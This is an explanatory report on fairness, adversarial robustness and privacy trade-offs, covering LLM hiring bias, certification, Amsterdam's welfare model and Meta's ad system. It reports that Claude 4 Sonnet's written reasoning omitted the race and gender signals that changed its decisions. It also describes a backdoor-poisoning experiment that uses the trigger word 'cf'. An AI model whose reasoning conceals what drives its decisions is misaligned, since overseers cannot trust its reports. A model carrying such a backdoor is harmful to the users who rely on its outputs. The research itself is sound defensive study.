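Simple paired tests can make a model look fairer than it will be in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with a standard résumé-screening test in which the prompt tells the model not to discriminate. As in earlier studies, this instruction almost eliminated racial and gender bias. They then kept the instruction but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, the gap in interview rates for the open model Mistral Small grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

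Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The bias remained at a similar size after Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about diversity, which had been the obvious explanation. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the bias, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers could not predict which combinations of details would produce bias, so an employer that tests one prompt learns little about whether another will be biased.

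Reading a model's reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the race or gender signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either characteristic. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) similarly found that five of seven models favored women without mentioning this preference in their reasoning.

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal representations. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about white people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction u associated with race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model read a résumé, they replaced v with

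v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u measures how far v points in the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. After the edit, every candidate has the same value b along u, so the model can no longer use differences in that direction.

The edit reduced the gaps in the four open models to less than 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to less than one. The researchers had calculated the directions from short artificial texts with explicit signals, but the edit also worked on real résumés with subtler clues, such as membership of an alumni group at Morehouse College, where most students are Black. The models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that developers can build protection into a model and that it will work across many prompts. But only someone with access to a model's internals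 can make the edit, so a company that uses a commercial model through the provider's servers has to rely on the provider to do it. The tests did not include detailed job descriptions and covered only two racial groups and two genders.

Context also affects bias outside hiring. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) had 11 models assign priorities to 15 pairs of emergency reports that differed in a person's apparent religion, gender or race. The six pairs that showed almost no bias in any model all described violence in progress. All the large differences came from the other nine pairs, so a test of only clear-cut cases would have missed the bias.

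### Open and hidden signals

Many paired tests are easy to recognise as tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models sets of four applications that were identical except for names typical of different racial groups, and asked them to rank the candidates. The models ranked all four equally every time. When asked in an open question what the request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. The models also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the result does not prove that they were hiding a preference. Identical applications give a model no basis for ranking, so this kind of test cannot detect a bias that affects choices between different candidates.

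Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications and balancing the names across quality levels. The models' responses then mentioned a fairness test, unprompted, in only 2% of cases, but the researchers still found little bias. Across 40,726 requests on hiring, lending and medical triage, none of 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. For hiring, the researchers could rule out an average ranking penalty of more than 0.052 places. Being first on the list improved a ranking by 0.11 places, at least as much as any racial difference they measured in the rankings.

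Names signal a person's group fairly openly, but models may behave differently when the signal is indirect. For example, a test can present the same message in standard English and in a dialect associated with Black Americans, without mentioning race. Vohra and Ravikiran cite 2024 work by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models responded more kindly when the text stated a person's group than when it only hinted at it. They also cite a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues, which found biased associations in models that seemed unbiased on explicit tests. According to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), dialect bias is stronger when a model compares people directly than when it judges them one at a time.

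Hidden signals of race sometimes help minorities, as college affiliations helped Black candidates in Karvonen and Marks's study. But training a model to respond well to explicit mentions of race may not change how it responds to the way people write. A model that shows no bias when tested with names may therefore still be biased against applicants who write their cover letters in dialect.

### The same model a year later

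A bias test measures a model as it was on the day of the test. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated one test over 13 months, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers. The test concerned venture capital rather than hiring, and each model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. Each model judged each of the 216 resulting founders 25 times. Half of the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the others had attended less prestigious universities in the same three countries.

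Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Its identifier, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, refers to a fixed version, and Facchini sent the same prompts. Even so, the pattern of nine measured effects, covering gender, origin and university, had changed. If the model's behaviour had stayed the same, a difference that large would have occurred by chance about once in 200 times. The extra investment for founders from elite universities fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and the advantage of French names over white American names, previously 0.30 standard deviations, disappeared. Facchini repeated the test five weeks later and detected no further change.

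The evidence supports a change in the overall pattern. There were only 36 names, and when Facchini allowed for differences between names and for multiple testing, none of the nine effects had changed significantly individually. Facchini also had no record of which model OpenAI's servers had reported using in 2025. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI changed the model itself or only how it ran the model, such as the safety filters or default settings, but the consequence for a company relying on the earlier test is the same.

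Replacing each of the four original models with its successor also changed the pattern of results significantly, although three of these comparisons also span a year. For DeepSeek, an audit that checked only the amounts awarded would have misleadingly shown a large improvement. Among the founders who received funding, those from elite universities got €30,435 more from the older model but only €9,403 more from its successor. However, the gap in the share of founders who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

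The models' preferences were much more stable in direction than in size. In all 16 runs of the original test, models favoured founders from elite universities, and they also favoured women. When Facchini tried six models on six pitches, the preference for elite universities was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. Facchini does not call this preference unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic and may be relevant to investors. Facchini suggests that models share a bias because they learn from similar data, but that a measurement of the bias applies only to the version tested. Facchini developed this theory after seeing the results of the first two rounds, so those results are consistent with it but do not independently confirm it.

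An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can avoid the problem by not changing the model. Customers of a commercial provider do not have that choice. Facchini examined the documents of six companies and found that none guaranteed a stable model in its contract. Stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. It announced the change in a changelog but did not indicate it in the model's responses. Facchini recommends recording which version produced each answer and repeating the audit whenever the provider changes the model, which may have to happen at short notice. OpenAI gave three months' warning that it would shut down GPT-4.1, although its policy promises six for a model of that kind.

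## Robustness to altered inputs, and conflicts between protections

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer. For example, an altered photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to a person, but the model labels it a dog. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes similar attacks that alter sound in ways nobody can hear, and others that make a detector misplace the objects in an image. Such alterations rarely arise by chance, but an attacker can find them with little computation.

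The method resembles training, except that the attacker changes the input instead of the parameters. The attacker calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the error, nudges every pixel in the direction that increases it, and repeats these steps while keeping the total change within a limit. Tiny changes can have a large effect because each layer of a network may amplify them. If 20 layers each double a change, it becomes about a million times larger.

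Ordinary models have almost no resistance to altered inputs. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested one on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. It classified 95% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but none when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

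### Training on altered inputs

The most common defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, the developer runs an attack to find the altered version on which the model does worst, then trains the model to give that version the correct label. In symbols, training tries to find parameters θ that minimise

average over the training data of: max error(θ, x + δ, y), for all δ within the limit

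where x is the picture, y its correct label and δ the alteration. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a model trained this way classified 47% of attacked test pictures correctly instead of none, but its accuracy on unaltered ones fell from 95% to 87%.

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because the attack used in training may miss the worst alteration. Many similar defences looked effective until someone tried a stronger attack. Researchers now compare models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results for 186 robust models published up to 2024. On CIFAR-10, the best of these classified 75.3% of pictures correctly under attack, with the same limit of 8, and 93.6% without an attack. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered pictures.

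ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, is harder. With a limit of 4, the 30 robust models in Bunzel's comparison averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack and 73.1% without one. Ordinary models of the same designs did 8.5 percentage points better on unaltered photographs. One of the stronger robust models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) scored 53.1% under attack and 79.1% without one, on a sample of 1,000 photographs. So a company that adopts such a model accepts more mistakes on unaltered photographs in return for protection that still fails on nearly half of attacked ones.

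### Certification by randomised smoothing

Certified robustness is a proof that a model's output cannot change when its input is altered within a stated limit. Checking this exactly for an ordinary network takes too much computation unless the network is small. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this problem by changing how the model decides. Its system makes many copies of the input and adds fresh bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy. The original model classifies each copy, and the system returns the most common class.

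They proved that this answer stays the same for every alteration shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

p_A is the probability that the original model assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and p_B is the probability for the second most common class. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

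The proof works because altering the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes cannot change much. With two classes, the share voting for the original answer is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − length/σ), where Φ converts a point on the curve back into a share. In the example, the share starts at 90%. It cannot fall below 75% after an alteration of length 0.3, and it cannot fall to 50% unless the length reaches 0.64. The proof needs no assumptions about how the original model works, so the method suits networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a longer radius from these probabilities alone.

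In practice, the system has to estimate p_A and p_B from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability, and each answer takes far more computation than usual. The noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. The results on ImageNet in 2019 were:

| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
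| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Another approach, which researchers were already trying before 2019, limits how much each layer can amplify a change. If the whole network cannot amplify any change by more than a factor L, then

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)

With L = 1, a lead of 0.9 gives a radius of about 0.64, the same as in the smoothing example, but the model processes the picture only once. Such models used to do badly on large datasets. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them up to billions of parameters and improved on earlier certified results for ImageNet by 8% at a radius of 1 and by 3% at a radius of about 0.14.

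A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If a model confidently mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue, the certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on all slightly altered versions of that scan. The usual measure therefore counts only answers that are both certified and correct.

### Alterations outside the limit

These radii are very small. An ImageNet photograph is usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 colour values. An alteration of length 0.64 spread evenly over all of them changes each by less than half a step on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacks used to test adversarially trained models on ImageNet are allowed to change every value by 4 steps, which gives a length of about 6, so certified and tested accuracies are not directly comparable.

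Many harmless changes are even longer. Brightening the whole photograph by 10 steps gives a length of about 15. The patterned glasses that fool face-verification systems are also well over the limit, with a length of about 12 if they change 1,000 values by 100 steps each. A proof can therefore cover every invisible alteration but not a slight brightening or a pair of patterned glasses.

Robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, a review of 74 studies, and recommend that robustness claims specify which change they cover, such as blur, fog or a stated level of noise. *Auto-ART* (2026) finds that testing with several measures of distance exposes failures that testing with only one misses. Some alterations have no natural measure of distance. For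 example, in a study that Mamun and colleagues describe, people who wore activity sensors labelled the same activity "typing" or "studying", and sometimes misspelled the label.

For language models, safety training lowers the rate of harmful answers but gives no guarantee against determined users.

### Private training and rare groups

Developers usually test one protection at a time, but a hospital or a bank may need several in the same model. Three experiments from 2019 and 2020 showed that one protection can weaken another.

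Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested whether private training lowers accuracy equally for everyone. In their clearest experiment, they trained models to recognize handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the dataset from 5,851 to 500. Without private training, accuracy was 97% on the 8s and 99% on the 2s, which were still common. With private training at an ε of about 6.2, accuracy fell to 77% on the 8s and 98% on the 2s.

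Private training clips long gradients. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits, so clipping removed more of the training signal from the 8s. Each group of 256 examples also contained only two or three 8s, and the noise could easily obscure their combined influence. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining clipping with noise.

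Private training also reduced a gender classifier's accuracy more on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones. The classifier had learned from 29,500 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. A privately trained model that judged whether tweets were positive or negative lost more accuracy on tweets in African-American English.

Giving rare examples more weight, the obvious remedy, conflicts with the privacy proof. The noise is set to hide a contribution of length up to C, the clipping limit. If a developer doubles a rare example's weight before clipping, clipping can undo the change. If she doubles it after clipping, that person's contribution can reach 2C, which is more than the noise was set to hide. She can add more noise, but that again harms rare groups most.

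*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposed a private training method intended to avoid the unequal loss of accuracy, but the problem persisted. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, surveyed later research and found that the gap grows as ε shrinks and varies with the model's design and the settings for clipping and noise. They also cite work showing that differential privacy and exact fairness between groups are incompatible, and that compromises between them reduce accuracy. This fits Feldman's proof that a model that cannot memorise must do worse on rare cases.

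### Robust training and privacy

Song and colleagues examined whether robust training makes membership inference easier. They applied six robust training methods, three of which came with proofs of robustness, to pictures of faces, clothes and everyday objects. Their attacker guessed that a picture was in the training data if the model's confidence in the correct label was high enough, either for the picture itself or for an altered version.

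All six robustness methods increased leakage. On CIFAR-10, the attacker was right 57.4% of the time against the ordinary model and up to 75.7% against a robust one, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker's reported "advantage", which is twice the margin over guessing, rose from 14.9% to as much as 51.3%.

Robust training requires the model to give the same answer for all slightly altered versions of each training picture. The model learns to do this much better for training pictures than for new ones. On pictures altered to fool it, the robust model classified 96% of the training pictures correctly but only 47% of the test pictures, and the attacker exploited that difference. Models also leaked more when the researchers altered more of the training pictures, allowed larger alterations or used larger models, which supports this explanation. The better of the two attacks was right 66.5%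 of the time when the limit on alterations was 2, and 75.7% when it was 8.

These models fitted their training data almost perfectly, which makes membership inference easier, and the researchers chose the confidence threshold that worked best for the attacker. Duddu and colleagues cite a later proof that more training data reduces the leakage from robust training. The result also does not extend to every privacy risk. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested whether robust training makes it easier to infer a person's race or sex from a model's output. On census data, the attacker's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. On a set of face pictures, the results for race and sex went in different directions, and the researchers could not draw a firm conclusion.

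### Robust training and unequal accuracy

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared accuracy across the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which all have the same number of pictures, so any differences could not be due to some classes being rarer than others. The table shows error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
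| Ordinary training, no attack | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Robust training, no attack | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Robust training, under attack | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Robust training raised the error rate by 23.5 percentage points for cats and 4.3 points for cars. It also protected cats the least. Attacks on the ordinary model succeeded every time for all four classes, while attacks on the robustly trained model succeeded 83% of the time for cats and 34% for cars.

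Xu and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which one class is more spread out than the other and therefore harder to recognise. Suppose the easy class has scores that average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has scores that average 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The dividing line with the fewest errors is at about −0.34, and it misclassifies 5% of the easy class and 12% of the hard one. If an attacker can move any score by 1, the best line is at about 0.24, closer to the hard class. Even when nobody attacks, this line misclassifies 1% of the easy class and 19% of the hard one.

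The classes in this experiment were animals and vehicles, so the results do not show that robust training harms protected groups. Xu and colleagues suggested that a robust face-recognition system might protect some ethnic communities less well than others. They also proposed a training method that limits how far any class may fall behind the average. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reported a significant improvement with another method, but a year later *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the fairness of robust models as "not satisfying".

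### Which protections affect which risks

Duddu and colleagues suggest that most such interactions come from memorisation and from overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on new data. A protection that increases either tends to expose the model to attacks that exploit it. The table gives their survey's main findings, leaving out each protection's intended effect.

| Protection | Risks it tends to increase | Risks it tends to reduce |
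|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Membership inference, reconstruction of training data, unequal accuracy | False claims that someone stole the model |
| Private training | Adversarial examples, unequal accuracy | Inference of race or sex |
| Fairness training | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, membership inference | Inference of race or sex |
| Removing unusual training records | Membership inference, bias against minorities | Adversarial examples |
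| Publishing explanations | Membership inference, reconstruction of training data, copying of the model | Undetected bias |

Some of these effects harm the people the protection is meant to help. A model trained to equalise error rates may memorise the records of people in a small group, which makes it easier to tell that those records were in the training data. Removing the memorised records and retraining the model does not solve this, because the retrained model memorises other records that were previously safe.

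Explanations can also reveal facts about the training data as a whole. Duddu and colleagues trained models on census records in which either 50% or 10% of the people were women. From the explanations alone, an attacker could tell which percentage a model was trained on up to 81% of the time when the explanations covered 15 facts about each person, and up to about 60% of the time when they covered 35.

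The entries in the table are tendencies, and most have exceptions. For example, private training has made models more resistant to adversarial inputs in some settings, and an attacker who knows how a developer achieved fairness may still be able to infer race or sex. The survey's framework agrees with most published results, but it rests on correlations and does not prove what causes them.

### Protections that support each other

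Privacy and robustness share some mathematics. Differential privacy and certified robustness both limit how much an output can change, the first when one record in the data changes and the second when an input is slightly altered. The first robustness guarantee for randomised smoothing came from inequalities developed for differential privacy, and Cohen and colleagues later replaced it with a stronger one.

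Fairness can also help privacy. Duddu and colleagues trained a model to predict income from ten facts about a person, while hiding race and sex from a second model that tried to infer them from its predictions. The impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, rose from 0.47 to 0.94 for race and from 0.30 to 0.91 for sex. An attacker who tried to reconstruct people's data from the predictions had an average error of 0.95, up from 0.85, on the researchers' scale. But the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 78%, and the privacy benefit disappeared when the model used 20 or 30 facts.

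Waheed and colleagues found a similar benefit in Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They poisoned some of the 67,349 training sentences, then fine-tuned the model to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. Each poisoned sentence contained the meaningless word "cf" and had the label the attacker wanted, so that the model would learn to give that label whenever the word appeared. The table shows how often the attack worked.

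| Poisoned sentences | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training limits the influence of each sentence, so a few poisoned sentences have little effect, but thousands that all push the model in the same direction can still affect it. The proven protection is much weaker than the protection observed in the experiment, because an ε of 1 for one sentence becomes an ε of 67 for 67 sentences together, which guarantees almost nothing. Private training also reduced accuracy on normal sentences by up to 2 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1.

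A defence designed for this attack deletes words that look out of place. It kept the attack's success rate at about 8% or less however many sentences the researchers poisoned, and reduced accuracy by about two points. Private training would seem to stop the attack in a test with only 67 poisoned sentences, but to do nothing in a test with 3,367. It is therefore a useful extra defence against small-scale poisoning, but a poor substitute for a defence built for the purpose.

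## Field trials: welfare checks in Amsterdam and housing advertisements at Meta

Few organisations let outsiders check whether bias mitigation works on real cases. Amsterdam did so with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Meta, which owns Facebook, had to change how it distributes housing advertisements after the US government sued it. Meta did not open its system to independent researchers, but some tested it by buying advertisements.

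### How Amsterdam built its model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit her home unannounced, and she may have to wait for her money in the meantime. According to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

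In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check to take over the initial review from caseworkers. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which, roughly speaking, adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the applicant, so staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It did not use sex, nationality or age, and the developers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

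The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, points out two problems with this data. Over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore learned mostly from people who had already aroused someone's suspicion. The label was also subjective, as the city admitted, so any prejudice among the staff who assigned it could pass into the model.

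### One model, four verdicts

Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

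The model was biased against foreigners by the first three measures and against the Dutch by the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation. An imperfect model cannot equalise all four measures when base rates are that far apart, according to the incompatibility theorem. Rates this high also suggest that the table describes data similar to the training cases, not ordinary applicants.

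The city decided to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so every group should bear that harm equally. It rejected the last measure in the table because it considered it a measure of the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because staff need to check only the flagged applications. For the false positive rate, they would also have to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

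But wrongly flagging the same share of all applicants in each group does not give equal treatment to people whose applications are in order. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch one, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, against 26% of the Dutch ones. This is because only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of the Dutch.

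### Reweighting

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

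The city ran the same kind of test on its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction. They wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases that merited investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data. In testing, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

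The bias against men, which the developers had not tried to correct, persisted. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city did not notice this because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially.

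### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Accounts of the pilot disagree about when it took place and how it worked. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August, while the Pulitzer Center story says officials had set March as the starting date. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July, but it describes the plan, so the start may have slipped.

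The second disagreement matters more. The Pulitzer Center story says that a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The city's entry supports Lighthouse Reports' account. It says that the model labelled every application, an enforcement officer checked the ones it had flagged, and benefits staff handled the rest and could refer more cases for investigation. People therefore saw every application, but only after the model had sorted it. The city had no independent human verdicts on the same cases to compare with the model's.

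In the trial, the model was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and its flags were justified about as often as the caseworkers' had been. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an overview of the same investigation, dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Its register entry now lists the model as out of use, but as of September 2025 it still described the model as fairer than the existing process and more accurate than staff.

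### Why the results changed

Investigations probably increased because the model was trained on data in which over half the cases were positive, so it predicted many positives. If 7% of ordinary applicants merited investigation and the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants still applied, it would flag 27% of all applicants, and only about one in nine of those flagged would merit investigation. The pilot's results were better than that, probably because ordinary applications are easier to clear than ones that had already attracted an investigation. Still, Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

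The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some difference between the test data and the pilot must have contributed, because the tests after reweighting had shown near-equality by nationality and still a disadvantage for men. Overcorrection is an obvious possible cause for nationality, since reweighting had pushed the model in that direction, but the developers had not reweighted by sex.

One possible cause is the applicants themselves, who applied a year or more after those in the test. Another is the officials who judged the flags, because a flag counts as wrong only if an official decides that there was nothing to find. If officials found fault more readily with migrants' applications, fewer of the flags on migrants would count as wrong, and the model would look biased against the Dutch even if it was not. The caseworkers would also look biased against the Dutch, as they did in the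 city's earlier test.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher figure for women would be about 98, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged 200 of the men, chance would produce a 22% gap only about one time in 70. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He wanted about 12 more months of testing, which was reasonable on statistical grounds, although any errors would have harmed real applicants.

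European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its analysis code to city officials, who ran it and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, though they saw no sign of manipulation and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. The city also could not fully reproduce its own work, which is a bigger concern. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding error.

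### The objection to the purpose

The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the developers to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 it called on the city to abandon the experiment as a threat to citizens' fundamental rights. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent, so running an algorithm on everybody was "disproportionate".

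No change to the training data could have resolved this objection, because Smart Check would still have scored every applicant to find a small minority, even if the false positive shares had stayed equal for years. The council members also had other priorities, such as benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought it illegitimate to judge people by a forecast based on the past behaviour of others. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. He also argued that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women worse off even if migrants as a whole were not. This cannot be checked from the totals the city released, because they cover sex and nationality separately but not in combination.

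Defenders of the project reply that the caseworkers were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said stopping the pilot meant choosing to return to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

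This reply is a good argument for addressing bias among caseworkers, but a much weaker one for using Smart Check. In the pilot, the model was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers were, and it sent more people to investigators without a noticeably better success rate. Replacing the caseworkers with this version would have led to more needless investigations, distributed no more fairly as far as anyone could tell. Developers can, however, measure a model's bias and try again. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

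### Meta's Variance Reduction System

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Meta's algorithms select which people in that audience see the advertisement. Even if a landlord targets everyone in a city, the algorithms may show the advertisement mainly to one racial group because they predict that its members are more likely to click. In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination in housing. It alleged that Meta deliberately classified users by protected characteristics and that Meta's algorithms had unequal effects on protected groups.

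Meta settled within a week. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at that time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It also agreed to stop using one of its advertising tools on housing ads and to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

"Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. It measures how far an advertisement's actual audience differs from the audience that could have seen it:

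variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Both ratios are based on impressions, meaning single showings of an advertisement to a user. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all impressions, from any advertiser, that the target audience received over the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions for this advertisement. If women have an eligible ratio of 50% but receive 60% of the advertisement's impressions, the variance is 10%, because a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratios. Meta calculates variance separately for sex and for race, using four racial categories: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

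Coverage is the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is below a limit of either 5% or 10%. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set coverage targets that rose in three steps during 2023.

### How the system changes who sees an advertisement

Whenever Meta has space to show a user an advertisement, it holds an automatic auction between the advertisements that target that user. The one with the highest total value wins:

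total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. It is one way ad delivery can become skewed, even when advertisers do not intend it.

The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid by a number above or below one. Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of 10, an action rate of 0.02 for a certain user and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 0.25, so it loses to a rival with 0.27. If the system raises the bid by 20%, the total becomes 0.29 and the housing advertisement wins. Meta measures the variance repeatedly while the advertisement runs, and a machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower the bid for each user. The model receives the latest variance measurement and a list of numbers that summarises the user, but not the user's race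 or sex. From these inputs it predicts which adjustment will reduce the variance.

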